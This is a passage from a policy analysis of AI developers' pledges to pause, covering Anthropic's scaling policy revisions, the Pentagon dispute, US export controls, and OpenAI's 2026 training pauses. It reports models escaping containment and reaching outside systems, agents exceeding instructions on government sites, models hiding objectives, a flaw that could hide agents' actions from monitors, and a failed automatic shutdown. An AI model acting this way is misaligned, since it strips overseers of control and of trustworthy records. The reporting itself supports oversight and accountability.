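A board that stopped a training run would face the same risk, and ambitious researchers would have an extra reason to leave. Such a board might still do better than the board of 2023 if it explained the danger and prepared its staff in advance. Employees can also use this power to push for restraint, as some did when they campaigned for slower development in 2026.

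### The board after the crisis

OpenAI's new board had the same legal powers as the old one. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had decided to dissolve her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

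In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the non-profit remained in control and held shares in the company worth about $130 billion. A stake of that size gives the non-profit a lot to lose from a long halt. Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that the non-profit is not overseeing the company as closely as the restructuring agreements intended, though it acknowledges that much of the relevant information isn't public.

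### Anthropic's rules for stopping

Two months before the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic had published rules that did not depend on directors intervening. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and placed its then-current models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

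Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of new models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. Its definition of scaling covered better algorithms as well as more computing power.

The rules relied on testing models before they became dangerous. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability without improved techniques. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to design tests that a model would fail at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

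Suppose the tests give a warning at level $T$, so the danger begins at $6T$. A model just below $T$ passes and continues training. It is next tested at just under $4T$, and the test gives a warning while the model is still about a third below the danger level. This margin depends on the quality of the tests, and Anthropic admitted that the science of designing them was young.

After a warning, Anthropic would stop training unless the security measures for the next level were already in place. It could restart in two cases:

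- It found that the test had been too cautious and that the model was not close to the next level of risk. It would then write new tests and update the policy before training continued.
- It had defined the next safety level and put the required security measures in place.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its plan let customers keep the models they already had, so a pause would not have cut off its existing income. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

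In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

Over the next two years Anthropic loosened many details of its policy. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold margin and allowed up to six months between full tests instead of three, saying that the shorter interval had left too little time for thorough work. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its level 3 security had to protect against, and it put its level 3 protections into use for the first time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the central promise not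 to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has its own stopping rule. If a model reached the "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model would reach that level in self-improvement if, for example, it let OpenAI make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

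OpenAI would have to do more than specify its safeguards, because it separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model. "Specified" is a fairly weak condition on its own, since a company can specify a safeguard before building it.

Under the framework, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's footnote had ruled out such a release as an excuse. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

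OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its own safeguards can achieve less when a dangerous model elsewhere raises the risk for everyone. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

One objection is that the clause lets the least careful serious developer pull standards down. If two companies adopted it, neither could use it to undercut the other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company with almost no safeguards would let both lower their safeguards almost to its level. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the condition is met.

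Its managers also make the safety decisions, and only the board can overrule them. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate can reject them or decide without the group. Any halt that management opposed would therefore have to come from the board, whose directors know how the crisis of 2023 ended.

### Anthropic stops promising to stop alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the most significant update yet. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep or improve its level 3 protections, for example, but it wrote about the stricter industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

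It retained a promise to delay development or release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The table compares this promise with the 2023 policy and OpenAI's framework.

| Situation | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company is clearly ahead | Pause or delay until safeguards are ready | Apply its full safeguards | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
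| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause or delay until safeguards are ready | Apply its full safeguards | Delay until it at least matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause or delay until safeguards are ready | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which pressure to continue would be greatest. Under the 2026 policy, one careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay. Google DeepMind also has a safety framework, which Anthropic describes as broadly similar to its own original policy.

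Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. That made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
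- The safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible", and as something that would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

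Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast. The critic wrote that they had used the policy to answer the complaint that Anthropic was breaking a vaguer promise not to advance the state of AI. If the critic is right, Anthropic benefited from the pledge before withdrawing it, as in Kydland and Prescott's account of promises that stop being worth keeping.

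Anthropic did not abandon a pause, because none was in effect, and it had the right to change its policy. The 2023 version allowed changes that the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. But readers of that version had good reason to expect a firmer commitment, since Anthropic had written that most updates would be incremental and had mentioned substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. Anthropic did not claim such an emergency in February 2026.

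Competition is also a weaker reason for changing course than it looks, because Anthropic foresaw careless rivals in 2023 and ruled them out as an excuse in its footnote. The ambiguous tests and the political climate come closer to being new circumstances. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the promise openly when it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them.

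Anthropic did not mention pressure from investors, customers or employees in its published reasons for withdrawing the promise. Such pressure may have played a part, since competition matters to a company partly because it affects revenue and the ability to raise money. But by Anthropic's own account, managers foresaw the drawbacks of stopping alone and withdrew the promise before it was tested.

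A long notice period, of the kind Kydland and Prescott recommended, would have made this harder, but Anthropic's policy set no minimum. In place of the old commitment, the company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve. These changes give outsiders more information about a decision to continue but no power to stop it.

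On 2 April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and described that day's changes as mostly clarifications. The sentence is still in the July version. It includes no test, deadline or condition for restarting, so Anthropic could go ahead with almost any model without clearly breaking it.

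## Security arguments and government pressure for speed, 2025 to summer 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if others did not, citing an American political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. On the same day Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (a post previously called secretary of defense), gave the company three days to drop its last limits on military use of its models. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Anthropic's new policy dealt with training and release, while Hegseth's complaint was about use. But Hegseth belonged to an administration that had treated AI as a race since its first week.

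### The case against slowing down

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told officials to review everything the government had done under Joe Biden's AI order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Biden had required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests.

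Trump also asked for a plan, which his advisers on science (Michael Kratsios), AI (David Sacks) and national security (Marco Rubio) signed in July 2025. They argued in The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They also wanted allies to build on American models, which is harder if American companies keep their best models to themselves.

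Some of the military benefits were already real. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the company allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems on its own. The first country to get such a model can repair its own systems before an enemy attacks them, and can attack enemies that haven't repaired theirs. Even a lead of a few months is valuable, so cyber operations are probably the security hawks' best example.

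Hawks also doubt that China would slow down if the United States did. In May 2025 The New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it had to. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans subject to AI that China controlled. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that month that the United States should beat China by innovating faster rather than copying European regulation.

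The argument gets stronger if recursive self-improvement is close. A lead of a few months could then keep growing, and a country that paused just before that point might never catch up. It would also have little to offer in any later negotiation over limits.

### How much a delay would cost

Trump has called the American lead "very substantial". Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If that is right, a complete six-week halt would use up about a fifth of the lead, and Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying a single training run would use up far less. A year-long halt would use up the whole lead. But the estimate covers only public models, and neither country publishes what its military can do.

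A country can also protect its lead by slowing its rival. Frontier training needs advanced chips, which American companies design and which China cannot yet make in comparable numbers. The Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips and for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking machines. Yet in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Sacks has defended chip sales as a way to keep other countries dependent on American technology. The sales might do that, but they are hard to reconcile with the belief that the United States cannot spare a few weeks for safety work.

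Chip export controls can allow time for restraint, but probably not indefinitely. Smugglers get around them, Chinese engineers learn to do more with fewer chips, and a rival that can't buy chips has more reason to make its own.

The hawks' argument also assumes that the leading country will control what it builds, since an American system that nobody controls would be a poor defence against China. Anthropic has told prospective investors that such control is uncertain. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and it warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. Companies list risks in investor filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits,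 so the warning doesn't show that a disaster is likely.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how the risk of coming second compares with the risk of an accident, as in Carlsmith's example of the two racing countries. The Action Plan addressed accidents by calling for research on controlling AI and for "constant vigilance" about unforeseen risks, but it did not propose that anyone wait for the results.

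### The fight over state laws

In 2025 state legislatures were the most likely source of compulsory restraint on AI in the United States, so the administration and its allies tried to stop them from regulating it. Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Sacks and Kratsios supported it, and it was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The ban, which its supporters called a moratorium, would have paused state lawmaking without restricting AI development.

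The ban's opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on state laws on privacy and children's safety online. She agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

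The 99-1 margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. The senators were also not voting for slower AI. The Democrat Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that removing the ban would let Congress write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership". Her examples of good state laws dealt with robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

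Trump then tried without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries" and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he used other levers:

- The attorney general would set up a task force within 30 days with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
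- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and the states on it would lose part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws.
- Sacks and Kratsios would draft a federal law to override the states, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which has nothing to do with training frontier models. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against that law, and members of both parties had circulated a draft bill to override some state laws temporarily, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But states were still legislating, and California and New York had both passed laws on frontier models.

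No state had imposed a hold on AI, so none of this ended one. But it made a future hold less likely, because states that restricted AI now risked losing money and being sued by the federal government. The Senate vote is still the clearest defeat in this period for the argument from competition with China, and the opposition came mostly from people who wanted to protect consumers, children and the powers of the states.

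### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government put far more direct pressure on Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not been written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

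These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If the company refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of military work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits.

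Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies that depended on it had up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

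The Pentagon had a reasonable argument. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officers would have to phone the company during an operation to get an exception to one of its limits, and no commander would want to depend on that. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), argued that a company may decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

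This explains why the Pentagon might change suppliers, but not why it punished Anthropic across the whole economy. Officials also did not behave as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and told him "we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Mythos.

Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. In April, the appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the designation, weighing the military's needs during an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September it upheld the designation under a 2018 procurement law by two votes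 to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What the dispute tells a firm that wants to hold back

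This dispute does not count as government pressure to resume scaling, because nobody involved ordered Anthropic to train a larger model or release one sooner. The company was willing to sell the Pentagon everything it had, on two conditions.

The Anthropic dispute still matters to a firm considering a pause. A firm that stops training also denies the military a better model it wants next year, and officials who saw two contract limits as an attempt to "seize veto power" might see a pause the same way. The firm could also lose far more than the contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as other customers cancelled. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling left contractors unsure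 what else might count as a supply-chain risk.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the more worrying precedent for such a firm, although he never carried it out. He wanted an existing model without restrictions. Forcing a company to train a new one would be much harder, since the government would need the cooperation of researchers, who could resign.

Firms also have some encouragement to show restraint. Anthropic kept its two limits and stayed in business, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within a day, so a firm that holds back alone can expect a rival to take its place.

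### The same government applies the brakes

Anthropic's Mythos model changed what some officials wanted. The company had given an early version to about 50 organisations so they could fix their software, and that spring the White House opposed its plan to add 70 more, citing national security and a possible shortage of computing power for government use. Banks were worried too. Trump was due to sign an order on testing advanced models on 21 May and had invited technology executives to watch, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand.

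Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune (2026) reported that technology executives had lobbied him against the order, although much of his movement favoured regulating AI. On 2 June he signed a narrower version (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Sacks had secured wording that ruled out compulsory licences, which he thought would help the biggest laboratories shut out competitors.

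Trump had a text and a date for signing it, people with a commercial interest objected, and he then signed a weaker text. This sequence is unusually good evidence that pressure for speed worked, though what the Commerce Department did ten days later fits that conclusion less well.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another company had claimed it could get round the safeguards on Mythos, and officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer. It maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

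In a reversal of their usual roles, security officials wanted a hold, and Anthropic, which had campaigned for caution, wanted to resume. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 with extra cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The known change was therefore to the product, not to the government defences the official had cited. Commerce did not publish the letter when it sent it, so it is hard to judge whether the conditions for ending the hold were met.

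Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the controls unprecedented and noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. That suspicion is understandable. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

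In August the White House finished a more general plan for vetting models, based on the June order. The three measures differed a good deal:

| Measure | Compulsory? | Models covered | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of 2 June | No | Those that the NSA judges to have advanced cyber capabilities | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Letter of 12 June | Yes | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A licence before any foreign person has access |
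| August framework | No | Closed models, which developers keep on their own computers | Known only to the participating companies |

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework would be kept secret, which left researchers and allied governments guessing how the vetting would work. The exemption for open models, which anyone can download, is odd for a security measure, because a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have copied it. The exemption makes more sense if the government also wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones, as the Action Plan had recommended.

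All three measures concern who gets a finished model and when. None limits training, so a company could comply fully and keep scaling. However, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought that vetting models before release could in effect slow frontier development.

The hawks seem to want an advantage, and speed is usually the way to get it. But when a model looked likely to help foreign attackers before the government had protected itself, the same administration was willing to take it off the market overnight. A company that wants official support for a pause would therefore do better to show that its next model would weaken American security than to argue about general risks to humanity.

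### Delay in Europe, expansion in China

European governments felt a similar pressure, though they worried about falling behind both the United States and China. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act was to impose duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. That September Mario Draghi, who had written the EU's main report on competitiveness, called for a pause in implementing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

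In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some duties under the EU AI Act. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun, and moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reasons for the delay included competitiveness and the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed to comply. The delay did not release any frontier model from a hold, and the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

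In China the best-documented pressure comes from local governments, which compete for investment and have subsidised computing power for AI companies. This pressure worried Xi Jinping. In July 2025 the *People's Daily* reported that he had asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The next month the central government nevertheless set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and similar products by 2027.

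Commercial pressure has also grown. Two leading developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now have outside shareholders who expect growth. This supports the hawks' belief that China would be slow to follow an American pause. But Xi's question also suggests that the central government sees some of the rush as wasteful, and it has more power to restrain its companies than the US government has.

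## OpenAI's training pauses and the calls to slow down, August to October 2026

No measure that the White House or the Commerce Department took in the summer of 2026 limited the training of new models. OpenAI still paused some of its training twice between July and October, each time after its models got out of closed research environments and reached outside systems without permission. In September a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention, and the heads of both companies called for slower progress.

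### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at that level triggers a halt. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and voluntarily told the White House that the release would be late. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model.

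The company gave a fuller account on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped several activities, for different lengths of time:

- Straight after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each piece of work separately before letting it restart.
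- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This pause was already over by 18 August.
- It was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.
- Much of the training and testing of Astra was waiting to move to more secure environments. Safety research would move first.

Smaller training runs continued, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on products for customers did too. OpenAI did not list pretraining among the activities it had stopped. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, called the slowdown an "indefinite training halt", which fits only the largest run. She also quoted Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

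The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimated that its monitoring systems use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity they watch. With a fixed supply of computers, that would reduce activity by about 17 per cent (1 − 1/1.2), equivalent to losing two months a year. The two-week pause took up less than 4 per cent of a year. The 20 per cent figure is an average that varies a lot, and it applies only to monitored work. But monitoring uses computing power for as long as it continues, and managers with revenue targets could reduce it much more quietly than they could end an announced pause.

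The monitoring also came with a small stopping rule. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules of this kind.

### Astra's release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced the delay. Astra was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026).

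OpenAI had probably met the weaker of its own conditions, to *specify* adequate safeguards, since by 18 August it had described stricter isolation, wider monitoring and continuous security tests. The stricter condition was to minimise the risk during development. OpenAI let Astra work go ahead only where that work met the new security standard, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of this.

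The condition for the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI wanted to assess how models behaved in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It did not say how much evidence would be enough or set a date. It could therefore start the run at almost any time, or wait indefinitely, without breaking a promise.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the day of the longer announcement that the company was also rewriting its safety framework. It had a good reason, since its managers had learned that a model can cause harm during training, well before anyone decides whether to release it. But this meant that the same people were setting the conditions, judging whether they had met them and revising them. The flu researchers of 2012 had also judged whether they had met their own conditions, but they could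 not rewrite the national rules they were waiting for.

### Eleven days in September

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. A short Reuters item in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a typo.

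This pause was shorter than the one in the summer but covered more. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. Such models now do some of the research, so stopping their tool use meant giving up much of that help for 11 days.

| | Summer pause | September pause |
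| --- | --- | --- |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run; Astra work that did not meet the new security standard | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Products already on sale |
| Length | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; no end date for the largest run | 11 days |
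| Condition for restarting | Stronger security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Validated fixes and further attempts to break the defences |
| Who judged it met | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| When the public learned of the restart | 18 August, after reinforcement learning had resumed | 23 October, for a restart on 1 October |

OpenAI also stated its September condition more loosely. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

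OpenAI said it had met these conditions. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before training restarted on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model involved in the incident did not go back into training. OpenAI planned to start that run over, with improvements to the model's alignment.

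Frontier models also stayed cut off from the internet during training. OpenAI will keep this restriction until it decides that its safeguards are good enough, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). The restart therefore resembled the end of the biologists' halt at Asilomar, where scientists resumed work under new rules.

Outside checks were much weaker. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They had found the vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year, so these may no longer have been present on 1 October. OpenAI told them it had since patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified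 the fixes.

OpenAI disclosed the restart the day after that report, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counted the 11 days from the incident. On that count, the public knew about the pause for only its last six days and did not learn that it had ended until 22 days afterwards. Eisenhower had promised to give notice before any nuclear test. OpenAI made no such promise about resuming training, and anyone who wanted to dispute whether it was ready could do so only three weeks after the restart.

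The September incident also tested the stopping rule from August. According to TechSpot, a person acknowledged the monitoring alert within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, staff exceeded it by about two hours. A hold can evidently fail for ordinary technical reasons, even when no one is pressing for speed.

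### Looking for commercial pressure

Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor the reports by Reuters and Condon mention an investor, customer or manager who asked for a restart. But OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gives its managers a motive to keep any pause short. Some of the timing may also reflect commercial pressure. The company released Astra 16 days after describing how much Astra work was still on hold, and it restarted training two days after its developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September.

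This is weak evidence, because a company that had finished its repairs would have restarted on the same dates. A company mainly worried about sales would probably have announced the restart at the conference or soon after, instead of keeping quiet for three weeks, and would have had less reason to discard a training run or keep its models offline.

Most of the pressure that reporters documented was for restraint. Condon described lawmakers and technical experts urging AI companies to slow down, and the Senate had opened an investigation into the July incident. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of them may have been customers or potential customers, so a short pause could have protected revenue. The main pressure against slowing down came from Trump, who told reporters in late September that the United States would not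 be "putting on brakes", though he was speaking about national policy and did not tell OpenAI to restart.

Commercial pressure could have influenced the decision even if nobody put it in a letter, because managers know what a day of idle research costs without being told. Settling the question would take internal records from late September showing, for example, that a proposed restart date was moved earlier or that a security team asked for more time and didn't get it.

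### Staff who left and staff who stayed

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused them of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. By the next day the post had 104 million views, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

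Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger kept his job. Anthropic's tolerance of this public admission gives its critics a good deal of help and may do more for the cause of restraint than one resignation.

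Employees have reasons to push both for and against scaling. Many own shares whose value depends on growth, and the value of those shares was one reason OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023. People who have spent a year building a model also usually want others to use it. But frontier companies depend on a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom would refuse to work for a firm they thought reckless. Anthropic is especially exposed to this risk because it has always presented itself as the careful developer.

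*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July, was the largest public expression of staff pressure for restraint. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government, rather than their employers, to act, and they did not threaten to resign. They sacrificed much less by signing than Coxon did by leaving, so the statement was a weaker threat, but it showed managers that a large group of their staff would welcome a coordinated slowdown.

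By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published advice titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Whether such departures slow AI development depends on the jobs of the people who leave. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced Anthropic's capacity to do that, at least until it replaced him. Robinson's job was to tell the public about risks, and when people in jobs like his resign, the company can train its next model just as fast, with fewer people inside to object.

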